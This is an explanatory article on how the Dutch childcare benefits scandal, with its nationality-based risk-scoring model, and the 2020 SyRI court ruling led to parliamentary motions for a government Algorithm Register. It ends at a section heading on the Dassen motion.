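# How the childcare benefits scandal and the SyRI ruling led to the Dutch Algorithm Register

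## The childcare benefits scandal and its risk-scoring model

The Algorithm Register (Algoritmeregister) is a public website on which Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The interior ministry launched it on 21 December 2022. By then, the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire) had been going on for years. The state had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefit, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Part of the scandal was a self-learning model that selected claims for staff to check. How much of the harm the model caused is less clear than accounts usually suggest.

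### Pay first, check later

Childcare benefit dates from 2005. Parents who work or study pay a registered childcare provider, and the state refunds part of the bill. The refund ranged from 33.3% for high incomes to 96% for low ones, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's report on the scandal. The Benefits agency (Toeslagen), then part of the Tax Administration, paid the benefit, supervised claims and recovered overpayments.

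The agency pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends, when parents must repay any surplus. Because the first payment had to go out within eight weeks, the agency often paid before anyone could check the claim. Politicians had knowingly chosen this system, which relied on trust. From 2011 they also pressed the agency to fight fraud, and the pressure grew with the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, applied for benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), described this shift in July 2020, when about 583,000 households received the benefit.

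### How the model picked claims

Staff at the agency built the risk classification model in 2013 and ran it monthly from April that year to November 2019 for childcare and rent benefits. State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen gave parliament the most detailed account of it on 26 November 2021, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

Each month the agency's payment system produced draft decisions on new and changed claims. Before payment, the model processed every draft, along with data on income, household and childcare costs, and extra data such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address. It compared each claim on a few dozen indicators. For childcare, these included the type of care, the distance between home and childcare, income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner.

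The model was trained on thousands of claims that staff had already reviewed by hand and found correct or incorrect. It searched these examples for statistical links and set cut-off values. Van Huffelen gave the example of a distance of 10 kilometres, beyond which errors might be more common. Indicators that sharply separated incorrect claims from correct ones received a heavy weight, and some values lowered the score. A small "own contribution", the part of the bill that parents pay themselves, often weighed heavily because staff had found more errors in such claims.

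The agency kept updating the model with new examples, some from random checks and others from claims the model itself had selected. Van Huffelen does not say so, but it seems hard to avoid concluding that a claim counted as "wrong" in these examples if reviewers had judged it wrong, and reviewers applied the law very strictly.

Every claim received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but it is unclear how many. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that they reviewed the top 100 each month, but also recorded that the agency said it checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then worked down the list. Van Huffelen wrote that the number depended on how many staff were available. The agency's later count, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*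 (2024), comes to about 26,000 childcare claims. That is about 325 a month over 80 months, so the number cannot have been fixed at 100 throughout.

The employee who opened a selected claim did not know its score or why it had been selected. The model did not determine entitlement. The employee checked the claim against the legal conditions and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents.

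Parents who were selected first had to wait. New applicants could go without money for a few months, while parents who already received the benefit kept the old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for. Amnesty describes the effect more broadly, as a suspension of payments. Parents also had to send documents, and if they failed to do so, or the agency failed to file them properly, the employee could cut a benefit the parent was entitled to. Until the end of 2019, staff could also stop and reclaim childcare benefit because some information was missing or a small part of the parent's own contribution was unpaid, as Van Huffelen's successor, Aukje de Vries, explained in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

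### "Dutch nationality: yes or no"

One of the indicators recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dutch citizens counted as "yes", even if they also held another nationality. All other applicants counted as "no", whatever their nationality, and this raised their score. A "no" could not get a claim selected on its own; other indicators also had to raise the score.

According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the agency included the nationality indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. The indicator lost its predictive value as the model took in more correct claims from non-Dutch parents. The agency dropped it for childcare benefit in October 2018 for that reason, and apparently not because it was unlawful.

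The data protection authority made that judgment in July 2020. Nationality matters for entitlement because a foreign applicant must live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model recorded the same "no" for people who did not qualify as for two groups who did: EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and non-EU citizens with a valid residence permit. An indicator that combined nationality with residence status would have predicted entitlement better and intruded less. The authority therefore concluded that the agency did not need the cruder indicator and that using it broke privacy law.

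The authority found that non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a manual check than Dutch applicants in otherwise similar positions, and it saw no objective justification for the difference. It therefore concluded that the processing was discriminatory from March 2016 to October 2018, the period it could document. The Tax Administration itself said the indicator dated from 2013.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November 2021 and published on 7 December, imposed a total fine of €2.75 million for three violations. Besides using the indicator, the agency had unnecessarily kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file and had used nationality to look for organised fraud. The finance minister disputed neither the facts nor the conclusions.

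In April 2022, De Vries reported that a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. According to the agency's documentation, its purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the country. For both benefits, her ministry had compared the roughly 79,000 people whom staff checked between 2014 and 2019 with all recipients. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were far more common among those the model selected than among all recipients.

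Amnesty International went further than the regulator and called the use of the indicator racial profiling, arguing that treating nationality as a sign of risk assumes people of some origins are more likely to cheat. Its researchers did not have the model, so they worked from the authority's report, parliamentary and ministerial papers, and two rounds of letters with the prime minister. They also objected that the model was a black box even to the civil servants who used it, and that it changed its own workings without a programmer's instruction. They recommended, among other measures, a public registry with detailed information on government algorithms.

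The data protection authority had also considered race, but it found no evidence that the agency had intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin or could have foreseen that effect. It therefore found discrimination by nationality only. The authority and Amnesty agree about what the indicator did but disagree about whether nationality serves as a proxy for ethnicity here. Amnesty's conclusion that it does is reasonable but remains an inference.

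### Full recovery, CAF 11 and the blacklist

A check could ruin a family because of the recovery rules. The agency read the law as all or nothing, so parents could lose the entire benefit for a missing signature on the childcare contract or for paying their own contribution late or incompletely.

In a hypothetical case, a low-income family has a childcare bill of €10,000 a year. At the 96% rate, it receives €9,600 and must pay the remaining €400 itself, but it pays only €300. A proportional rule would count €9,900 as the real cost, set the benefit at €9,504 and reclaim €96. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the family owes €9,600, a hundred times as much. Poorer parents face larger debts for the same bill because their benefit rate is higher. A high-income family with the same €10,000 bill and €100 gap, at the 33.3% rate, would owe €3,330.

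If the agency had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. According to Amnesty, the agency's anti-fraud work had to cover its own costs, which gave the agency a reason to recover as much money as possible.

The Tax Administration placed many parents under suspicion as a group. In 2013 it set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to find people who organised benefit fraud for others, and the team often looked at childcare organisations. In the case known as CAF 11, the Tax Administration suspected a childminding agency of fraud and in 2014 stopped the benefits of the parents who used it. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and in 2017 judged it disproportionately harsh.

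CAF cases began with tips, for instance from municipal health services or the police, about problems such as inconsistent childminders' timesheets. The Tax Administration told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model did not select these cases, but that staff sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores afterwards. In December 2021 the finance ministry nevertheless told parliament that CAF investigations within the agency had not used the model, and De Vries had to correct this four months later.

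The agency also used nationality manually in its CAF work. In January 2014, after a tip that 120 to 150 people had filed tax returns with false gift deductions, it pulled the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit. About 6,000 of them had claimed childcare benefit. The agency's own analysts found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

The Tax Administration also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Staff used this database to record suspicions of fraud, and it made no predictions itself. Marijnissen, Ploumen and colleagues (2021) stated in *Motie van het lid Marijnissen c.s* that many people had ended up on it unlawfully and that it was still unclear who had received their data. In April 2022 the data protection authority imposed a fine of €3.7 million over the FSV, more than for all three nationality violations together.

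### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

Accounts of the scandal often attribute the false accusations to algorithms. Computer Weekly has written that the Dutch tax authorities "used algorithms to falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents". The trade magazine Computable described officials who for years trusted computer models that judged citizens automatically. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the press release for its report, presents the false accusations as a result of the profiling built into the system. The report itself, however, calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not trace all the harm to it.

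In its *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the Benefits agency counted more than 80,000 people whom the model had selected for either benefit. The government's recovery organisation had recognised about 5,500 of them, or 7%, as victims of the scandal. Most recognised victims had not been selected by the model and were harmed in other ways.

The total number of victims is disputed. By June 2021 some 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that senior officials and ministers had ignored internal warnings. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*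 (2026), the ministry did not expressly deny this, but said nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. It will not reclaim the money. The usual phrase "tens of thousands of victims" now needs a caveat, as does the figure of 5,500, which is based on the same recognitions.

The agency also examined whether staff had treated cases selected by the model more harshly than others. Employees who had never handled such cases went through 600 childcare files that the model had selected and 600 that the agency had picked only because the benefit was high, and two outside professors reviewed the work. Treatment appeared similar in the two groups, and it was harsh in both. When parents had not fully answered a request for documents, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases from the model and in 14 of 197 from the comparison group. In the rest, staff reduced or stopped the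 benefit without asking again.

The researchers compared what happened after selection and deliberately left open whether the selection was right, so their findings do not fully clear the model. If staff treated everyone harshly, it matters a great deal whom the model selected, and it disproportionately selected poor, single and non-Dutch applicants. Between 60 and 70% of the selected claims were reduced or stopped. Some of those parents would probably never have been checked otherwise.

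The ruinous debts came from the recovery rules and the officials who applied them, and CAF 11 began without the model, so the algorithm did not cause the scandal as a whole. But the model arguably steered a vulnerable group, partly on discriminatory grounds, into a process that was already brutal.

### What outsiders could not see

The model was technically never secret. A 2013 parliamentary paper listed it among the measures against organised benefit fraud, and that same year the deputy ombudsman questioned its nationality indicator, warning that rules not designed to discriminate could still do so in practice. But parents who received a request for documents could not connect it with a risk score. Those who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer, and the employee handling the file did not know why it had been selected for review.

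Even the data protection authority struggled to find out which data the agency used. In July 2017 the Tax Administration assured it in writing that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the agency's director withdrew this assurance as incorrect or incomplete. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, later said that the Tax Administration had misled his investigators several times, as Nextens reported in *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

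RTL and Trouw suspected that parents with a second nationality were the target, Computable wrote at the time. They were right about the fraud investigations, where staff requested second nationalities, but the risk-scoring model's only nationality input was whether someone was Dutch.

The day after Amnesty's report appeared in October 2021, the MP Renske Leijten asked the government to make the system public. Van Huffelen replied a month later with more than seventy documents, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources, but could not promise that the set was complete. The agency had last run the model two years earlier.

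## The SyRI system and the court ruling of February 2020

SyRI (System Risk Indication) allowed several public bodies to combine their files on the residents of a neighbourhood and search them for signs of benefit, tax or labour fraud. It was separate from the Benefits agency's risk classification model. On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague declared the legislation behind SyRI non-binding, five months before the data protection authority reported on childcare benefit.

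### From request to risk report

Officials were linking files in this way long before they had a specific law for it. In 2005 the Waterproof project compared water use with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities, to find people who falsely claimed to live alone. SyRI got its legal basis in 2014 through a change to the SUWI Act, which governs the bodies that carry out work and income schemes. Article 64 covered data exchange against fraud in general, article 65 covered SyRI, and chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree set out the details. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, both objected that the plans hardly limited the data officials could collect. Parliament adopted the legislation without debate, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

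According to the judgment of The Hague District Court (2020), two or more public bodies first had to form an alliance to start a SyRI project. The alliance could include municipalities, the Employee Insurance Agency, the Social Insurance Bank, the Tax Administration, the immigration service and supervisors such as the labour inspectorate. Its members sent the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment a request stating the aim and duration of the project, the data each would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use. A national steering group advised the minister, who announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette.

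One of the five projects that began under the new law covered "vulnerable neighbourhoods" in Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam. It followed the "neighbourhood-oriented approach", in which a team investigates addresses in one area for benefit and tax fraud. The minister said such projects also served to improve living conditions and offer care to people who avoided it.

The decree allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, property, debts, pensions, education, benefits, fines and civic integration. For health insurance, officials could use only the fact that someone was insured. The participants sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, kept the key in a separate file, and ran the coded records through the risk model.

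The State told the court that the model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator carried points, and the less likely it was to occur, the more points it carried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off is 10, that a mismatch between registered addresses scores 4 and that a sudden jump in a bank balance scores 7. A person with just one of these stays below the cut-off, but a person with both scores 11 and becomes a "potential hit". The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as a couple registered at two addresses or a person with several lock-up garages and vehicles, but it never published the real list or the points.

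The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to the analysis unit of the labour inspectorate, where staff removed false positives and decided who was worth investigating. The minister then sent risk reports on these people to the participating bodies. Police and prosecutors could ask for them too. A report could stay in a central register for two years. No authority could use it as the only ground for an enforcement decision. Within four weeks of passing on the hits, the foundation had to destroy the files it still held.

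State Secretary Tamara van Ark told the MP Buitenweg that, as far as she could establish, the risk reports in Capelle had not led to a single investigation (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). A draft of the project report, which officials had published by mistake, stated that there had been no investigations. The final version omitted this, and Van Ark could not find out why. Buitenweg quoted the report as attributing the lack of investigations to flags that mostly concerned known or outdated information, whereas Van Ark had earlier pointed to wrongly completed data fields.

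SyRI flagged 1,263 addresses in Rotterdam, according to The Correspondent. But de Volkskrant reported in June 2019 that the system had not uncovered a single case of fraud (cited in Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021).

### The claimants, the UN brief and the State's defence

A coalition of civil society groups sued the Dutch State in March 2018. It included NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights and privacy organisations, and an association of psychotherapy practices. The trade union FNV joined later that year. Two well-known writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, also sued, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show a concrete link between SyRI and their own data. Nobody flagged by SyRI took part, and Dommering (2020) remarks in his case note that the judges were reviewing a statute without a victim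 in front of them.

In October 2019 Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court an amicus brief, a submission by an outsider to the case. Dommering believed this was a first in Dutch proceedings. The American Society of International Law quotes Alston's warning of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". In OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from the Netherlands on digital welfare states and human rights*, Christiaan van Veen, whose project at New York University helped to prepare the brief, writes that Alston also pointed out that comparable Dutch systems aimed at tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. The case had started as a fairly ordinary privacy case but now also concerned the treatment of poor neighbourhoods.

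The State argued that SyRI did little more than compare existing government records for discrepancies, using a simple decision tree that did not learn. It said that a risk report was only a possible starting point for an investigation, and that people who were not flagged suffered no harm. At the hearing on 29 October 2019, the judges pressed the State's lawyer on the secrecy. The lawyer replied that people would game the system if they knew the risk indicators. For example, they might leave their taps running if they knew that low water use was one. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), also written by Van Veen, reports that some of the audience snickered.

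The judges also asked why SyRI projects targeted poor areas. The State's lawyer conceded that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more fraud there. The State considered it reason enough that more people in these areas received benefits.

### Why the law failed the "fair balance" test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Its second paragraph allows a government to interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The Hague District Court agreed with the State that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the sums involved, including €153 million in social security fraud, showed a pressing social need. The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results, but the court held that the State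 did not have to prove the system's effectiveness in advance.

The law failed at the next step, where the court asked whether its benefits and the intrusion were in "fair balance". The court relied on *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about British police keeping DNA profiles. It took from that judgment the principle that a state using new technology has a special responsibility to get the balance right.

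The court gave most weight to the fact that the State had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the judges. They therefore could not verify the State's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree. They assumed in the State's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but the law would have allowed it to.

The law also did not oblige anyone to tell residents that officials had processed their data or filed a risk report about them. A notice in the Government Gazette announced each project, and residents of Bloemhof and Hillesluis, two Rotterdam neighbourhoods, received a letter, though the law did not require this. Anyone could ask whether the register held a report about them, but few would think to ask without a reason to suspect one existed. Human Rights Watch (2020) therefore slightly overstated the problem when it wrote that people had no way of knowing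 or challenging their risk scores.

As a result, nobody outside the system could check its output. People who were the subject of a risk report could hardly contest its reasoning, and others whose data was used could not tell whether that use was justified. The State argued that the labour inspectorate had validated the model, but the court saw no evidence of how. The court also could not establish whether the safeguards were strong enough to prevent bias against, for example, people with a low income or an immigration background. The human check in the second phase did not solve this, because its method was also secret.

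The court also found it hard to think of any personal data that fell outside the 17 categories. Each participating body judged only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the full combination of data beforehand. The steering group could only advise, and its members had an interest in fighting fraud. The State had carried out one privacy impact assessment for the legislation, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied, and could not explain why individual projects did not need their own.

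The court concluded that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared article 65 and chapter 5a non-binding. It objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other legal safeguards that could make up for it. The court therefore stopped short of requiring the model to be public, and a secret model under strict independent review might have passed.

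### What the court did not decide

Risk profiling remained lawful in principle. The court distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which judges had accepted profiling based on a limited set of data and objective criteria. It also left article 64 in force, so public bodies could still exchange data to combat fraud.

The court found only a risk of discrimination. It accepted that the State had used SyRI only in "problem districts", but held that this was not necessarily disproportionate. It gave no opinion on whether SyRI broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions, although it found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life.

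The court's refusal to order the State to publish anything is the part of the ruling most relevant to the later register. The claimants had asked for the risk models and indicators from Capelle and one other project. The court said that they could seek these through the administrative courts, and that the State did not have to disclose them just because the legislation was unlawful. Nobody had asked for a public register of algorithms, and the court did not mention one.

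### The legal commentary

Lawyers have argued mostly about the court's reasoning. The court tested the law against article 8 of the Convention, which belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate legal order from the EU. EU fundamental rights must offer at least as much protection as the Convention and may offer more. But the court also used EU law to interpret the Convention, by reading the data protection principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation into article 8.

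Dommering calls this a curious circular argument. He thinks the court should also have based its ruling on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR principles. Appelman and colleagues also find the step poorly justified, since the court could have applied the GDPR directly alongside article 8. They suspect that relying on the Convention gave the court more flexibility and spared it a technical analysis, which might have involved referring questions to the EU's highest court. They also warn that a long debate over whether SyRI counts as big data or machine learning can distract from how a risk report affects a person.

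Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius are milder critics, who find the use of the GDPR "a tad strange" but see no major problem with it. They consider the reasoning solid apart from two slips about the relation between privacy and data protection, and they agree that the State explained disturbingly little. (Zuiderveen Borgesius discloses that he is on the editorial board of NJCM's journal.) The criticism of how the court reached its decision seems sound, but it hardly affects the outcome, because the secrecy would also have counted against SyRI under the GDPR's own transparency principle.

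Van Veen was disappointed that the court accepted fraud detection as a pressing social need. The court also did not address whether the law was clear enough to serve as a legal basis. Rachovitsa and Johann argue in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI* that digital welfare schemes are likely to fall short of such basic requirements of legality.

### No appeal

The State did not appeal, as Van Ark told parliament on 23 April 2020 in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). No SyRI projects were running by then, and she would not consider new requests. In *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (Platform Burgerrechten, 2020), a letter to the cabinet about a new data-sharing bill, the claimants' coalition took this to mean that the government agreed with the court. Van Ark's reasons were more practical.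 She stressed that the court had endorsed the use of new technology against fraud, but admitted that SyRI had not proved efficient or effective. She wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards.

### From one statute to a general register

Neither the judgment nor Van Ark's letter proposes a register. MPs linked SyRI to a register later, when they cited the system in a motion of January 2021. The ruling supports the case for a register but does not require one. It concerned a single statute and made openness, or an adequate substitute, a condition for using SyRI lawfully. A register, by contrast, gives the public general information about many systems, whether or not a court has found fault with them.

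If the Algorithm Register had existed in 2018, an entry on SyRI could have listed its purpose, legal basis, participants and data sources in one place. Most of this information was already public, but scattered across the decree and the Government Gazette. An entry would have met the court's main objection only if it had also described the model's indicators, scoring and validation. The State had withheld these details from parliament and the judges because it feared people would game the system, so it seems unlikely that it would have published them in the register.

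Even a complete register entry would not have told a resident of Capelle that the minister had filed a risk report about them, narrowed the 17 categories of data, or put an independent reviewer in place before a project began. The court also wanted safeguards in the law itself. It gave little weight to the letter that residents of Bloemhof and Hillesluis received, because no law required it, and it might well have treated a voluntary register entry the same way.

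## Parliament's demands and the coalition agreement, 2019 to 2022

MPs had asked for more openness about government algorithms well before the SyRI ruling. In a motion in the 2017–2018 records of the Tweede Kamer, the House of Representatives, MPs called on the government to aim to publish how algorithms with a considerable impact on citizens worked, along with their source code and information about the data files behind them. If there were strong reasons not to publish, they wanted a technical audit for discrimination and other harm.

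### Annual reports and a duty to report

In May 2019 *Menselijke grip op algoritmen*, by Middendorp (2019), an MP for the liberal VVD, argued against compulsory full openness. He feared that it could harm security and privacy, force companies to share commercially sensitive information and help people evade the rules. The State's lawyer used the argument about evasion in the SyRI case five months later. Middendorp also thought that full openness would explain very little about algorithms that use artificial intelligence. He preferred "meaningful" transparency, such as telling people that an algorithm had played a part in a decision and explaining in simple terms how.

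Middendorp's plan covered companies as well as public bodies and borrowed from financial supervision. In their annual reports, organisations would describe their high-risk algorithms, the risks to people, their internal controls and the algorithms' results. Outside parties such as accountants would check this information, and a public algorithm supervisor would enforce the system. He wanted a government taskforce to work out the details. He did not propose a central list, so citizens would still have had to consult each organisation's report separately.

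Ministers rejected the taskforce in a letter of 15 October 2020 (Kabinet, *Brief van de minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2020). They thought the existing consultation bodies were good enough, and set up a project group of civil servants to draw up a policy agenda on rules and supervision. That agenda later included the register.

Two other MPs, Kees Verhoeven of D66 and Harry van der Molen of the CDA, focused on the government's own algorithms. Verhoeven told Computable that algorithms were spreading unchecked through government and that nobody kept track of them centrally. On 29 May, in *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*, Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) asked for a guideline on algorithms with potentially drastic consequences for civil rights. The guideline had to cover an impact analysis of the algorithm and its dataset,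 and how public bodies would publish them. They also asked for a proposal for supervision.

On 10 September the pair tabled another *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen* (2019). They wrote that the House had already backed independent supervision and that the cabinet was working on a proposal. They wanted that proposal to include a duty to report intrusive algorithms, because the government had no clear picture of what its own organisations were using. This came closer to a register than anything in Middendorp's paper, but they did not specify who would receive the reports or whether the public could read them.

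In October 2019 the cabinet sent parliament non-binding guidelines on data analysis by public bodies. That year the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners also studied supervision for the interior ministry. It found no legal gaps in existing supervisors' powers over government algorithms and advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. Neither the cabinet's letter of October 2020 nor the policy agenda that followed in June 2021 included a duty to report.

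### The questioning committee and the cabinet's resignation

The parliamentary questioning committee heard witnesses on the childcare benefits scandal in 2020 and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), in December. The cabinet responded on 15 January 2021 and resigned the same day. It stayed on as a caretaker for almost a year, so the same ministers had to answer parliament's new demands.

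The Kabinet's response to the committee apparently did not include a register, since neither of two summaries of the response lists one. *Reactie op uw rapport* (2021), a letter from the Kabinet to Amnesty International, lists the main measures as better public services, safeguards against discrimination and against unlawful use of nationality, more open government, and closer links between policy and implementation. In July 2022 the Kabinet summarized the response again and mentioned data use and IT, access to justice, and the harshness of decisions.

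In motion no. 19, Marijnissen and colleagues noted that the committee had not examined unlawful selection by nationality, fraud detection outside the Benefits agency or parliament's role as co-legislator. They wanted proposals for a full parliamentary inquiry. The committee's report prompted the debate of 19 January 2021, but given these omissions, MPs' concern about nationality in risk models more likely came from the data protection authority's report of July 2020.

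MPs tabled 41 motions in the debate. They voted on 26 January, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*. Marijnissen postponed the vote on motion no. 19.

### The Klaver motion

Jesse Klaver, the leader of GroenLinks, tabled motion no. 16 with seven MPs from other parties. They argued that removing the nationality indicator did not remove the risk of discrimination, because a model could build much the same profile from place of birth, postcode or even an IP address (Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues, 2021, *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*).

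They asked the government to exclude nationality, ethnicity and place of birth completely from all risk models, profiles and blacklists in government, and to make sure that self-learning algorithms did not use them either. They also asked it to set up an algorithm register describing three things:

- which algorithms the government uses
- for what purpose it uses them
- on the basis of which datasets

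Klaver wanted "everyone" to be able to "supervise" whether algorithms discriminate. His request was broader than the one of 2017–2018 because it had no impact threshold, but it sought much less detail. He did not ask for source code, indicators, weights or error rates. He also set no deadline and did not ask for participation to be compulsory.

The three items do not quite fit the aim. The list of banned variables omits postcode and IP address, although Klaver had just named them as possible stand-ins for origin. An outsider would therefore have to spot their use in the register, but a dataset can contain dozens of variables, and a reader cannot tell from its name which ones a model uses. Parents could have learned from the three items that the agency's model scored their childcare benefit claims and which records it used, but not necessarily that lacking Dutch nationality raised the score.

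Only the PVV and Forum for Democracy (FvD) voted against the motion. All four parties of the outgoing coalition (VVD, CDA, D66 and ChristenUnie) supported it. On the same day, however, the House rejected a ban on using nationality or ethnicity for risk profiling in law enforcement, with the VVD, CDA and ChristenUnie voting against it. These three parties rejected a narrower version of the complete, government-wide exclusion they supported, which suggests that they did not take Klaver's wording literally.

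### SyRI and the legal framework

SyRI came up in a different motion, in which Esther Ouwehand of the Party for the Animals (PvdD) asked the government to withdraw a bill then before the Senate. The bill covered data processing by partnerships of public bodies and private parties, and critics called it "Super-SyRI". In *Motie van het lid Ouwehand c.s*, Ouwehand, Marijnissen and colleagues (2021) wrote that the Ministry of Social Affairs had been forced to stop using SyRI because judges could not check how it worked "under the bonnet". They also wrote that automated risk selection had played a large role in wrongly labelling parents as fraudsters. That is hard to maintain, since the model had selected few of the recognised victims.

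The House rejected the motion. D66 was the only coalition party to support it, and Henk Krol, who had signed it, is not on the list of those in favour.

The connection between SyRI and the register is therefore fairly loose. Klaver's motion, which led to the register, was about discrimination and did not mention SyRI. Ouwehand's motion cited the court ruling but did not ask for a register, and it failed. Both motions grew out of the same distrust of secret risk models, and Klaver, Ouwehand, Marijnissen and Farid Azarkan of DENK signed both.

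In *Motie van het lid Azarkan*, Azarkan (2021) asked for a legal framework governing how the agencies that carry out government policy use artificial intelligence and algorithms. He cited the Council of Europe's conclusion that existing law was inadequate. The motion, no. 35, passed with the same majority as Klaver's.

### The reply of 29 January 2021

Right after the vote on Klaver's motion, his party colleague Tom van der Lee asked for a letter explaining how the government would carry it out. Raymond Knops, state secretary at the interior ministry, responded three days later, on 29 January, with the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2021).

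Knops responded only to the part of the motion about personal characteristics and did not mention the register. The cabinet had already promised a government-wide survey of the use of nationality, and he added ethnicity and place of birth to it. He planned to find out where organisations used these characteristics, although the request was to exclude them. In June he explained that risk models could still use nationality or ethnicity if there was an objective justification and the distinction was proportionate.

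He replied to Azarkan that the cabinet agreed a sound legal framework was important, but that algorithms already fell under data protection law, administrative law, the constitution and human rights treaties. Much of this law consisted of open norms that needed interpretation. The cabinet was considering which parts of its 2019 guidelines to make compulsory, and wanted to wait for the European Commission's proposal on artificial intelligence.

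Knops also cited *Aandacht voor algoritmen*, a report that the Court of Audit had published on the day of the vote. He concluded from it that central government mostly used simple algorithms with limited impact on citizens, and that a human was involved whenever a learning algorithm was applied. The second point is not very reassuring, since an employee had also reviewed every claim that the childcare benefit model selected.

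### When did the government announce a register?

The register next came up because Rotterdam's own audit office criticised one of the city's algorithms in April 2021. The algorithm estimated which people on social assistance might be receiving money unlawfully. It could pick up ethnic background indirectly, for example through how well someone spoke Dutch. People the city called in for a check could not find out why the algorithm had flagged them.

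Two GroenLinks MPs then asked Knops for an exact timetable for Klaver's register. He gave none in his answers of 3 June (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021, *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet*). He wrote that the ministry was still studying whether a register was useful and necessary. He added that municipalities were responsible for keeping track of their own algorithms and that he had no overview of which ones they used. Rotterdam, Amsterdam, Utrecht and the province of Zuid-Holland were already testing their own registers.

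A week later, on 10 June, four members of the cabinet sent parliament the policy agenda that the project group of civil servants had prepared. In the Kabinet's *Voortgang AI en algoritmen* (2021), they promised to study how a register could make the use of algorithms more transparent, and named the Klaver motion as the reason. They planned to look first at the experience of Amsterdam, Utrecht and Rotterdam, then run a trial with a transparency instrument "such as an algorithm register". A table in the same letter lists an "algorithm register (or alternative instrument with a comparable function)" as in development. It was still undecided whether the register or its alternative would be binding.

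This is the closest the cabinet came in its 2021 letters to announcing a register, but it did not fully commit to one. In a further letter on 21 October, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021), Knops reported on the survey of nationality, ethnicity and place of birth, and promised only to inform the House about the register at the end of the year. Five days later the cabinet told Amnesty only that various public bodies were gaining experience with a register.

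### The Dassen motion: from voluntary to compulsory

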